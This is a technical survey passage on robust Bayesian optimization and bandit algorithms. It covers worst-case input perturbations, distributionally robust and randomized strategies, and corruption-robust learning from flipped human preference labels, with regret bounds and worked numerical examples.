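*Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) improves the guarantee with the robust-BPE algorithm. Robust-BPE extends Batched Pure Exploration, which Li and Scarlett introduced in 2022 for the ordinary problem. All readings in a batch arrive together when the batch ends, as in a clinical trial that treats many patients at once.

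The algorithm keeps a set of candidate centres. In each batch it does the following:

1. It collects every input that the adversary could reach from some candidate.
2. It plans the whole batch in advance by repeatedly picking the most uncertain of these inputs, much as Robust GP Phased Elimination does.
3. When the readings arrive, it computes confidence bounds from this batch alone.
4. It drops every candidate whose worst upper bound is below the highest worst lower bound of any candidate.

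The narrower intervals for pre-chosen inputs apply here too. Let $h$ be the largest half-width of any interval at a reachable input. A surviving candidate $x$ then satisfies

$$g(x^*_\varepsilon)-2h\le\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x^*_\varepsilon)}L(x')\le\min_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)}U(x')\le g(x)+2h,$$

where the middle inequality holds because the algorithm did not drop $x$. So the $\varepsilon$-regret of every survivor is at most $4h$. Ma and colleagues obtain $6h$ by a longer route, which makes no difference to the rate. After a batch of $n$ evaluations, $h$ is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_n/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

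Few batches are needed because their lengths grow quickly. For example, for a Matérn kernel with $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$, batch $i$ can be about $T^{1-2^{-i}}$ evaluations long. With a million evaluations in total, the first four batches contain about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 evaluations, and the fifth contains the rest.

Ma and colleagues also define a cumulative regret, $\sum_t r_\varepsilon(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the centre that the algorithm selects in round $t$. The sum uses the worst-case value of each centre and ignores the value at the perturbed input where the evaluation takes place. It therefore does not measure the regret of the trials themselves, but it makes the result comparable with ordinary regret. Robust-BPE keeps the sum to order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms, the same rate as without an adversary.

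For a single report, this gives an $\varepsilon$-regret of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, compared with $\gamma_T/\sqrt T$ for StableOpt. The table shows the number of evaluations needed for the same Matérn kernel, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Growth | At $\Delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| StableOpt | $\Delta^{-4.67}$ | 46,000 |
| Robust-BPE | $\Delta^{-2.8}$ | 630 |
| Lower bound | $\Delta^{-2.8}$ | 630 |

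Robust-BPE therefore achieves the best possible rate for the Matérn kernel, up to logarithmic factors. Its advantage over StableOpt is greater for rougher functions, because StableOpt's guarantee approaches zero only when $\nu>d/2$, while robust-BPE's does for every $\nu>0$.

The first step can be wasteful because it includes neighbours that are clearly not the worst ones. Ma and colleagues show that the algorithm can skip any neighbour whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound in the same neighbourhood, since the adversary would never choose it. The guarantee stays the same.

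### Who chooses the radius and the distance

Both algorithms take $\varepsilon$ and $d$ as given, and neither checks them. The readings contain information about $f$ but not about how the input will be perturbed after the search.

Sometimes the application supplies both. In the lake experiment, they follow from the size of the region of interest, a rectangle that extends 1.0 from its centre in depth and 100.0 in length. In other cases the choice is closer to a guess. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues suggest that one might tune $\varepsilon$ like any other parameter if it serves a larger goal. Their example is the training settings of a neural network, where settings on a broad peak might work better on new data than settings on a narrow one. They leave open whether this is true, and without an answer there is no natural value for $\varepsilon$.

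In the two-peak example, guessing the radius wrong leads to a worse result. A user who assumes a radius of 0.02 will choose the narrow peak, and if the true radius is 0.06, they will get 0.40 instead of 0.68. A user who assumes 0.06 when the true radius is 0.01 gets 0.78 instead of 0.90.

In general, the norm bound limits the damage in both directions. Suppose the user finds an input with regret at most $\Delta$ for an assumed radius $\hat\varepsilon$, and the true radius is $\varepsilon$. For Euclidean distance on a domain without gaps or dents, moving the input a further $|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|$ can change its value only by a limited amount. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale $l$, this gives

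$$r_\varepsilon(x)\le\Delta+\frac{B\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|}{l}.$$

With $B=2$, $l=0.2$ and a radius that is wrong by 0.04, the extra regret is at most 0.4. A small error in the radius therefore adds limited regret when the function is smooth, but the bound is of little use when the function can change a lot over a distance the size of the error.

The input StableOpt reports comes with a lower bound on its worst-case value. This bound remains valid if the true radius is smaller than assumed, since the adversary has fewer options, but the value can fall below it if the radius is larger. The user can compute a valid lower bound for any other radius without new evaluations, because the confidence bounds hold at all inputs at once. That bound may be loose where the search collected few readings.

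Choosing the wrong distance can be worse than choosing the wrong radius, because the distance may leave out a whole direction of perturbation. The lake rectangle allows for large horizontal shifts but only small vertical ones. In the robot task, a third target location would not be covered. The film groups depend on how the clustering method measures similarity. Each group has about 21 films on average, and a single misplaced film can determine the value of the whole group.

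A larger radius or a more permissive distance is safer, but on the polynomial this kind of caution lowers the value by 20 points if no perturbation occurs. The max-min objective also doesn't account for how likely each perturbation is. If shifts are random and large ones are rare, a user may prefer an input with a high average value, or one that does well under every plausible distribution of shifts.

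## Random input noise, shifting distributions and randomized choices

StableOpt uses a max-min objective to report a single input whose value is as high as possible under the worst-case perturbation. Often the threat is milder, because the perturbation may be random, with probabilities the user knows exactly or roughly, or an adversary may have to choose it without knowing which input the user will pick.

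For example, suppose a robot hand can grasp an object at point A, B or C. The hand either lands where it aimed or slips one centimetre to the right. Point C is just left of a better spot, so a slip there improves the grasp. The table gives the quality of each grasp, with the best value of each objective in bold.

| Aim | No slip | Slip | Average if 10% of grasps slip | Worst average if 0–40% slip | Worst case |
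|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 | **0.66** | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

### Averaging over random input noise

If the input moves by a random amount $\xi$ with a known distribution, the natural goal is to maximize the average value

$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(x+\xi)\big].$$

With a 10% chance of slipping, this favours A, even though a slip there ruins the grasp.

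The noise is usually continuous, so the average is an integral of an unknown function. *Unscented Bayesian Optimization for Safe Robot Grasping* (Nogueira, Martinez-Cantin and colleagues, 2016) approximates this integral with the unscented transformation, which replaces the noise distribution with a few representative points. For $d$ coordinates with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $v$ in each, the points are $x$ and the $2d$ points at distance $v\sqrt{d+a}$ from it along the coordinate axes, where $a$ is a free parameter. The point $x$ has weight $a/(d+a)$, and every other point has weight $1/(2(d+a))$.

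The approximation is good for smooth functions but can be crude at a sharp peak. The earlier function has a narrow peak of height 1.0 and a broad one of height 0.8. With $v=0.06$, the true averages at the two tops are about 0.52 and 0.70 if the slopes continue far enough. The unscented transformation gives 0.40 and 0.68 with $a=0$, and 0.65 and 0.73 with $a=2$. It ranks the broad peak first in both cases, but its error at the narrow peak is over 0.1.

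Nogueira and colleagues use the weighted points twice. During the search, they average the expected improvement over these points, where expected improvement is the expected amount by which an evaluation would beat the best value so far. At the end, they report the input with the highest weighted average of the posterior mean, which requires no new evaluations. The second step matters because the first only weakly penalizes unsafe inputs. Expected improvement is never negative, so a neighbour that would ruin the grasp lowers the average no more than one that would merely fail to improve on the best value.

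They compared this method with ordinary Bayesian optimization on test functions and a simulated robot hand. They scored each reported input by sampling random perturbations of it.

| Task | Mean, ordinary | Mean, unscented | Worst sample, ordinary | Worst sample, unscented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional function | 4.86 | 4.93 | 2.88 | 4.66 |
| Grasping a glass | 0.421 | 0.452 | 0.080 | 0.252 |
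| Grasping a mug | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.051 | 0.059 |

The stated goal is to improve the average, but the improvement is modest, and on the mug the average is slightly lower. On the first two tasks, the worst samples improve much more than the average does. Nogueira and colleagues give no regret bound.

*Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) treats the random influence as a separate variable $w$ that the optimizer can set during the search but not afterward. The objective can be the average of $f(x,w)$ over $w$, the worst case or one of several measures in between, such as a low quantile. For the average, averaging the confidence bounds on $f(x,w)$ over $w$ gives confidence bounds on the objective.

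In each round, the algorithm considers two inputs, one that could be best according to the upper bounds and one that looks best according to the posterior mean. It picks the one with the wider confidence interval and evaluates it at the most uncertain $w$. The multiplier on $\sigma$ is random:

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2\ln n+\chi_t},$$

where $n$ is the number of combinations of $x$ and $w$, and $\chi_t$ is a fresh draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. With 1,000 combinations, the multiplier averages about 4 in every round. A standard choice that grows with time would be 6.3 after 100 rounds for a failure probability of 0.05.

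The expected cumulative regret is then of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T\ln n}$, where each round contributes the regret of the input that currently looks best. This guarantee holds when $f$ is a random draw from the GP.

### When the probabilities themselves may shift

An engineer who measured a 10% slip rate in the laboratory may face a different rate in a factory. Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, address this problem. Their objective $f(x,c)$ depends on an input $x$ and a context $c$, here whether the hand slips. The user has a reference distribution $P$ over contexts and considers every distribution within a distance $\alpha$ of it:

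$$\max_x\;\min_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\alpha}\;\mathbb E_{c\sim Q}[f(x,c)].$$

With $\alpha=0$, the objective is the average under $P$. When $\alpha$ is large enough to admit every distribution, $Q$ can put all its probability on the worst context, and the objective becomes max-min.

In the grasping example, $P$ has a slip rate of 10%. If the true rate can differ from this by up to $r$, A is the best choice for $r$ below 0.15, B for $r$ between 0.15 and about 0.57, and C beyond that. B is therefore a compromise that optimizing either the average under $P$ or the worst case would miss.

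Kirschner and colleagues measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy. For a finite number of contexts with probability vectors $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$, this is

$$d(Q,P)=\sqrt{(\mathbf q-\mathbf p)^\top\mathbf M(\mathbf q-\mathbf p)},$$

where the matrix $\mathbf M$ contains kernel values between contexts. If slipping and not slipping count as unrelated, a change of 0.3 in the slip rate is a distance of $0.3\sqrt2\approx0.42$. If their kernel value is 0.8, the same change is a distance of only 0.19. The radius therefore has no meaning until the user has decided which contexts are similar.

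In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each input, it finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest average of the upper confidence bounds. This is a convex optimization problem with one variable per context.
2. It chooses the input $x_t$ for which this lowest average is highest.
3. It observes the context that occurs and a noisy value of $f(x_t,c_t)$, and updates the model.

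The robust regret adds up each input's shortfall from the best achievable worst-case average. If the set in round $t$ has radius $\alpha_t$ and contains the true distribution, this regret is at most of order

$$\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+B'\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t,$$

where $B'$ measures how strongly the value of an input can depend on the context. The first term comes from the width of the confidence intervals, as for GP-UCB. The second arises because the algorithm learns from contexts drawn from the true distribution but is scored on the worst one. Both lie within $\alpha_t$ of the reference, so they are at most $2\alpha_t$ apart.

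With a constant radius, the second term grows in proportion to $T$. Kirschner and colleagues argue that this seems unavoidable without further assumptions, because a context may never occur during the search. If the hand never slips, the optimizer cannot learn that slipping ruins the grasp at A. For the set with slip rates of 0–40%, it will keep choosing A and lose 0.06 per round relative to B. The bound is much looser. For unrelated contexts, its second term is about 0.85 per round, although no grasp can lose more than 0.16.

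The problem disappears if the optimizer can choose the context, as in a simulator. It then evaluates $x_t$ in the context where the model is most uncertain, and the regret is of order $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ for any radius. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Quadrature Optimization* (2020) treats a related problem by sampling functions from the posterior.

Another solution is to use the contexts observed so far as the reference and shrink the set as data accumulate. If the contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the radius

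$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\left(2+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{6t^2}{\delta}}\right)$$

is large enough with high probability, and the second term in the regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. In the grasping example, suppose that 10% of observed grasps slip, the two contexts are unrelated and $\delta=0.01$. Even an optimizer that already knew all six values of $f$ would choose C for about the first 90 rounds, B until about round 1,600, and A from then on.

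Kirschner and colleagues tested the algorithm with $\beta=2$. On a synthetic function where the three objectives had different solutions, the robust regret of both StableOpt and an algorithm for the average grew linearly with the number of rounds. A second task used real wind-power data. A supplier promises an amount of energy for the next hour, earns 1 per promised unit delivered and 0.1 per surplus unit, and loses 5 per missing unit. Promising one more unit gains 0.9 if there is enough wind and loses 5 otherwise. If the distribution is known, the promise with the highest average payoff is therefore the amount that wind power falls short of about 15% of the time.

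The reference distribution came from the previous 48 hours. StableOpt was too conservative to do well on either revenue or robust regret. The distributionally robust method had almost no robust regret, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it directly optimizes robust regret.

The convex problem in step 1 limits this method to a small number of contexts. Micheli, Balta and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context*, avoid it by measuring distance as the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the upper confidence bound at $x$ changes by at most $L(x)$ per unit of context, no distribution in the set can lower its average by more than $\alpha L(x)$. The algorithm therefore maximizes

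$$\mathbb E_{c\sim P}\big[\mu(x,c)+\beta\sigma(x,c)\big]-\alpha L(x).$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ centimetres, applying this rule to the true values in the grasping example gives scores of 0.60 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.46 for C. The scores for A and B match the exact worst averages. The score for C is too low because the rule subtracts the effect of lowering the slip rate by 30 percentage points, although the rate starts at 10% and cannot fall that far.

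Micheli and colleagues measure regret against the best average under the true distribution instead of under the worst distribution in the set. When the set is built from past contexts, their method's regret with a squared exponential kernel is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. On one test function, 100 rounds took 44 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for a competing robust method.

In the experiments, the non-robust setting $\alpha=0$ worked about as well as the robust version when the algorithms learned the context distribution from data. The robust version did better in an example where the reference distribution stayed wrong throughout. Distributional robustness thus seems most useful when the context distribution in later use has a lasting difference from the one during the search that cannot be learned from past contexts.

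### Randomizing the choice

Suppose an adversary controls whether the hand slips. C guarantees 0.5, the most any single input can guarantee. But if the adversary must decide without seeing the user's choice, the user can do better by picking B or C at random.

| | No slip | Slip | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B with probability 25%, C with 75% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

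Slipping hurts B and helps C, so an adversary who does not know which one is in use cannot hurt both. At these probabilities the two effects cancel. Adding A to the mixture would not raise the guarantee.

The gain can be much larger. If two inputs are each worth 1 in a different condition and 0 in the other, always choosing the same one guarantees only 0, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average of 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the average, though, and a single grasp can still be worth just 0.3. It also depends on hiding the draw from the adversary, who could otherwise reduce the mixture's average to $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times0.5=0.45$, which is worse than always choosing C.

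Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, look for the best such mixture when $f$ is unknown. There are $m$ possible conditions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$, values of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, and the optimizer can set the condition during the search. Their algorithm, GP-MRO, simulates a repeated game against an adversary. Let $U_{t-1}(x,\theta)$ be the upper confidence bound, capped at 1. In each round:

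1. The simulated adversary assigns each condition a weight
$$w_t(i)\propto\exp\left(-\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{T}}\,\sum_{j<t}U_{j-1}(x_j,\theta_i)\right),$$
so conditions in which the earlier choices looked good lose weight.
2. The optimizer chooses the input $x_t$ with the highest weighted average $\sum_iw_t(i)\,U_{t-1}(x,\theta_i)$.
3. It evaluates $x_t$ in the condition where the model is most uncertain.

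After $T$ rounds, GP-MRO reports a mixture that picks each of $x_1,\dots,x_T$ with equal probability.

The grasping example shows how this produces the right proportions. Suppose $f$ is known. The optimizer chooses B when the weight on slipping is a little below one half and C when it is a little above. Each choice of B shifts the log ratio of the weights toward slipping in proportion to $0.9-0.3=0.6$, and each choice of C shifts it back in proportion to $0.7-0.5=0.2$. Three choices of C therefore balance one of B, which gives the mixture in the table.

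Let $\tau^*$ be the best guarantee of any mixture. If the confidence bounds hold, then

$$\tau^*\le\frac1T\sum_{t,i}w_t(i)\,U_{t-1}(x_t,\theta_i)\le\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_tU_{t-1}(x_t,\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}.$$

The first inequality holds because $U$ is never below $f$ and $x_t$ is the best response to the weights. The second is the known guarantee for this way of updating weights, which does almost as well for the adversary as the best fixed condition. Replacing $U$ by $f$ on the right costs at most the average width of the confidence intervals, and step 3 keeps that width small. For $\lambda\ge1$, the reported mixture therefore guarantees at least

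$$\tau^*-\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}}-4\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\gamma_T}{T}}.$$

Most of the loss comes from not knowing $f$. If the six values in the grasping example are unrelated, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$, the first loss is 0.006 after 10,000 evaluations and the second is 0.38. The bound guarantees that the mixture is at least as good as C alone only after about 200,000 evaluations.

Sessa and colleagues also consider a weighted sum of the average under a reference distribution and the worst case, with weight $\chi$ on the worst case. This is a form of distributional robustness in which the adversary can replace a fraction $\chi$ of the reference distribution with any other distribution. With a reference slip rate of 10%, the best choice is A for $\chi$ below 1/6 and B from there up to about 0.44. Above that, randomizing between B and C is better than any single choice.

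GP-MRO did better than StableOpt on the polynomial from the earlier perturbation tests. It chose randomly between inputs near the stable optimum and inputs near the ordinary maximum. This works because the adversary had to fix the shift before the input was drawn.

The main application was a simulated self-driving car approaching a slower car with a human driver. The best single plan was to brake and stay behind. GP-MRO's mixture sometimes overtook on the left and sometimes on the right, so the other driver could not reliably block it. In 1,000 simulations it overtook 408 times, whereas the single plan never did. The reported results count overtakes and distances travelled but not collisions or near misses. The scores came from a formula, although the method is meant to learn them from people. The simulated driver reacted to the mixture's probabilities, not to the manoeuvre chosen. A real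 driver could see which side the car was taking and respond, which would weaken the guarantee.

Recent work applies similar ideas to security problems. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) studies games in which each payoff requires a computationally intensive simulation. To find which payoffs matter, it solves many resampled versions of the game and measures how much the solution varies. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), which does not use Bayesian optimization, combines randomized choices with distributional robustness. In its game, each of the adversary's moves is a whole distribution within a limited distance of a reference distribution.

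## Learning from preference labels when some are flipped

So far, every evaluation has returned a number. People often cannot give a numerical rating but can say which of two options is better, such as which of two answers is more helpful. The learner then has to infer the objective from these preference labels. As in the dueling methods for biased readings, any offset that the two options share cancels. But a label records only which option won, and an adversary can reverse it.

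### From reward differences to labels

The usual model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, gives each option a hidden reward $r$. A person who compares $a$ with $b$ prefers $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a\succ b)=F\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad F(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

When $a$ and $b$ have equal rewards, a label favours $a$ with probability 50%. This rises to 55% if $a$'s reward is higher by 0.2, 73% if it is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Labels are therefore noisy even without an adversary. When $a$ is better by 0.2, about 45% of labels favour $b$.

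The estimated rewards are the values that make the observed labels most likely. If 55 of 100 people prefer $a$, the estimated difference in reward is $\ln(55/45)\approx0.2$. If an adversary flips ten of those 55 labels, only 45 favour $a$, and the estimate becomes $-0.2$.

In this section, the corruption budget $C$ is measured in flipped labels. Each flip changes a label by exactly 1, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so limiting the number of corruptions is the same as limiting their total size.

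*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) uses this budget. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a context (such as a question), picks two actions (such as two answers), and receives one preference label. The adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. Earlier work on finitely many options assumed that the adversary corrupts the comparisons before the learner picks a pair. The regret adds up how far each of the two chosen actions falls short of the best one, so picking a bad answer just to test it still increases the regret.

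The reward is linear, $r(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi(x,a)$ lists $d$ known features of action $a$ in context $x$ and $\theta$ contains their unknown weights. A label comparing actions $a$ and $b$ depends only on the feature difference $z=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$. Suppose the features of an answer are its length and accuracy. Comparing a long answer with a short one of equal accuracy gives information about the weight of length but not the weight of accuracy. If nearly all comparisons are between equally accurate answers, accuracy is a poorly explored direction, and a few flipped labels among the remaining comparisons can reverse the sign of its estimated weight.

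### Weighting labels by uncertainty

The remedy adapts the weighting that He and colleagues used for numerical readings of linear functions, so labels in poorly explored directions count for less. The learner keeps the matrix

$$\boldsymbol\Sigma_t=\lambda\mathbf I+\kappa\sum_{i<t}w_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$ and $\lambda>0$ keeps the matrix invertible. The number $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the slope of $F$ over all reward differences that can occur. It matters because where $F$ is nearly flat, a large change in reward hardly changes the probability of a label. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

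$$u_t=\sqrt{z_t^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma_t^{-1}z_t}.$$

It has the same role as the posterior standard deviation in a GP. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus $\beta$ times the uncertainty of the comparison.
2. It gives the comparison the weight $w_t=\min\{1,\chi/u_t\}$, where $\chi$ is a fixed threshold. The weight does not depend on the label.
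3. It receives the label $o_t$, which is 1 if the first action won and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimate by solving
$$\lambda\theta+\sum_{i\le t}w_i\big(F(z_i^\top\theta)-o_i\big)z_i=0.$$

A flip changes $o_i$ by 1, so it changes the sum in the last equation by $w_iz_i$. In the norm that defines the uncertainty, the size of this change is $w_iu_i$, which the weighting rule keeps at or below $\chi$. Later comparisons can only make it smaller. All $C$ flips together therefore contribute at most $\chi C$, and the confidence multiplier is

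$$\beta=\sqrt\lambda\,B+\chi C+\sqrt{\frac d\kappa\ln\frac{1+2T/\lambda}{\delta}},$$

where $B$ limits the length of $\theta$ and $\delta$ is the failure probability.

Di and colleagues set $\chi=\sqrt{d/\kappa}/C$, which makes the allowance for flips about as large as the allowance for ordinary noise. With $d=10$, $\kappa=0.2$ and $C=100$, the threshold $\chi$ is about 0.07. If $\lambda=1$ and every feature difference has length 1, the first label in a new direction gets a weight of 0.07, and labels in that direction reach full weight only after about 1,860 comparisons. In return, 100 flips add about 7 to $\beta$. Without weights, they would add $C/\sqrt\lambda=100$, as in the widened GP-UCB rule.

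Most labels in a new direction are probably genuine, and they get less weight too. The regret proof shows what this costs. In each round, the regret is at most of order $\beta u_t$, and the sum of $\kappa w_tu_t^2$ over all rounds is at most of order $d$, up to logarithms. For rounds with full weight, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total of order

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{dT}{\kappa}}\approx\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}.$$

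In rounds with reduced weight, $w_t=\chi/u_t$, so $\kappa w_tu_t^2=\kappa\chi u_t$. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to at most about $d/(\kappa\chi)$, and their regret is of order

$$\frac{\beta d}{\kappa\chi}\approx\frac{dC}{\kappa}.$$

The total is $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$ up to logarithms, so the dependence on $C$ is additive.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, but for a link function whose slope is $\kappa$ even when the rewards are equal. The logistic function $F$ is steepest there, with a slope of 1/4, and a learner that has found good actions mostly compares options with similar rewards. A second algorithm for logistic labels estimates the slope at each comparison and has a regret of order

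$$dB^{1.5}\sqrt T+\frac{dBC}{\kappa}+d^2B^2\left(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac B\kappa\right).$$

The factor $1/\kappa$, which grows exponentially with $B$, no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$. It remains in the corruption term because the adversary can save its flips for comparisons where the slope is small. The last term can also be very large. For $d=10$ and $B=3$, $\kappa$ is about 1/405 and the last term is about 150 million. If there is no corruption and we ignore constants, the new bound becomes smaller than the old one only after about 1.4 billion rounds.

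The algorithms need an upper limit on $C$. If the user does not have one, the first algorithm can run with an assumed tolerance $\bar C$. If the adversary flips at most $\bar C$ labels, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. If it flips more, there is no useful guarantee. A tolerance of $\sqrt T$, or about 316 flips in 100,000 rounds, at most doubles the uncorrupted bound if we ignore constants. The earlier impossibility result for adversaries who see the choice rules out a much better compromise. The experiments used synthetic data and did not involve language models.

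### When the worst outcomes matter most

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the weighting rule to sequences of decisions. In each episode, the learner follows a policy, which determines its action in every situation, and produces a trajectory of states and actions. A person compares this trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory and gives one label, which the adversary may flip after seeing it. The learner cannot get a second label for the same trajectory, so it cannot reduce the effect of a flip by repeating the comparison.

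The goal is to maximize the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories. If a policy earns 1 on 90% of trajectories and 0 on the rest, its CVaR is 0.9 for $\alpha=1$, 0.5 for $\alpha=0.2$ and 0 for $\alpha=0.1$. The learner estimates the reward with uncertainty weights as before, then chooses the policy with the highest possible CVaR over all $\theta$ in the confidence set.

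For known transition probabilities, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic and smaller terms. Here $K$ is the number of episodes and $C$ is a known upper limit on the number of flips, while $d$ and $\kappa$ have the same meaning as before.

The first term is the cost of learning from clean labels, and the second is the extra cost of the flips. For $d=10$, $\kappa=0.2$, $\alpha=1$, $K=100{,}000$ and $C=100$, they are

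$$\frac{10}{0.2}\sqrt{100{,}000}\approx15{,}800\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10\times100}{0.2}=5{,}000.$$

Each flip thus adds 50 to the bound, and the two terms are equal at 316 flips. The next table varies only $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Clean term | Corruption term | Flips at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 5,000 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 158,000 | 500,000 | 32 |

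The corruption term grows faster because CVaR is a weighted average in which a bad trajectory can count up to $1/\alpha$ times as much as in an ordinary average, and the damage from flips may fall entirely on those trajectories. For the clean term, the proof also uses the fact that the weights average to 1, which reduces the factor to $1/\sqrt\alpha$.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large. With $B=1$, no algorithm's regret can exceed 2 per episode, or 200,000 over 100,000 episodes. The theorem's full bound, with a failure probability of 0.01 for each of its three parts, is about 2.1 million for $\alpha=1$. It drops below the trivial limit only after about 15 million episodes. The value $\kappa=0.2$ is also optimistic, since it implies that reward differences never exceed about 1 and that no option is preferred over another with probability above about 73%. If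 differences can reach 3, $\kappa$ is about 0.045, and both terms are more than four times as large.

Ni and Lai tested the weighted method on a small synthetic problem with nine policies, four outcomes and two reward features. With $C=20$ and $\alpha=0.2$, its regret after 6,000 episodes was between 2,600 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that gave every label full weight and widened the confidence set by $C/\sqrt\lambda$ had about twice the regret. The weighted method did better in all ten trials under each attack.

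A third method ignored corruption and sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones because its confidence set was smaller. But with known transitions, that set contained the true reward parameter throughout the run in only eight of ten trials at $C=60$ and in none at $C=80$. The experiments show that weighting is better than simply widening the confidence set, but not that either is better than ignoring corruption over 6,000 episodes. The theory assumes a linear reward and a planner that finds the exact optimum, and neither the theory nor the experiments involve language models.

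### Fixed datasets with a corrupted fraction

The additive bounds are useful when flips become rare relative to the number of labels. If the fraction of flipped labels stays at 1%, then $C=0.01K$, and with $\alpha=1$ and the values above, the corruption term is $0.5K$. The bound on average regret then never falls below 0.5 per episode.

Many systems learn from a fixed dataset, where it is natural to assume that a constant fraction $\eta$ of the comparisons is corrupted. Suppose $\eta=1\%$ and $a$ beats $b$ in 50.5% of the true labels. An adversary can flip enough labels to lower this to 49.5%. The labels then look as they would if $b$ were better, so no amount of data can reveal which is better.

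The adversary can do more harm if the relevant comparisons are rare. If only 2% of the dataset concerns accuracy, the adversary can alter half of those comparisons by altering 1% of the whole dataset. An option that wins 90% of them can then appear to win only 40%. Guarantees for fixed datasets therefore depend on coverage, meaning how well the data span the relevant directions.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give such guarantees against an adversary who can alter both labels and trajectories. Their algorithm estimates the reward with a trimmed likelihood. It fits the reward, keeps the fraction $1-\eta$ of comparisons that are most likely under this fit, refits the reward to those, and repeats until the likelihood hardly improves. Trimming removes comparisons whose labels are unlikely under the fit, whereas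 uncertainty weighting does not depend on the label.

When the data cover every feature direction (uniform coverage), the algorithm passes this reward estimate to an existing method for finding a policy from corrupted data. With weaker coverage, it builds a confidence set around the estimate and looks for a policy that does well under every reward in the set. The remaining shortfall under uniform coverage is nearly proportional to $\eta$, with an extra factor of $\exp(\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)})$. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, it is of order $\sqrt\eta$ or $\eta^{1/4}$.

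The table gives these functions of $\eta$ alone, without the factors for the number of features and the length of a trajectory.

| Corrupted fraction $\eta$ | Uniform coverage | $\sqrt\eta$ | $\eta^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The nearly proportional rate is clearly better than $\sqrt\eta$ only when corruption is very rare. At 1% the two are almost the same.

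*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to $n$ agents with different rewards, such as vehicles sharing a road. Each comparison comes with one Bradley–Terry label per agent. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change.

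With $m$ comparisons and uniform coverage, the Nash gap is at most of order

$$n\,\eta^{1-o(1)}+\frac{n}{\sqrt m},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that goes to zero as $\eta$ does. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The required coverage can be much weaker. It is enough that the data cover one equilibrium and the cases in which a single agent departs from it. The error that remains is then of order $n\sqrt\eta$.

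The single-agent method for reaching $\sqrt\eta$ has no counterpart for games. Nika and colleagues use the fact that a true equilibrium must have a nearly minimal gap under every reward in the confidence set. They can estimate how this gap changes with the reward because the data cover that equilibrium, and they use the estimate to search for the worst case. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, so they also give a faster algorithm for a weaker kind of equilibrium, and its error is also of order $n\sqrt\eta$.

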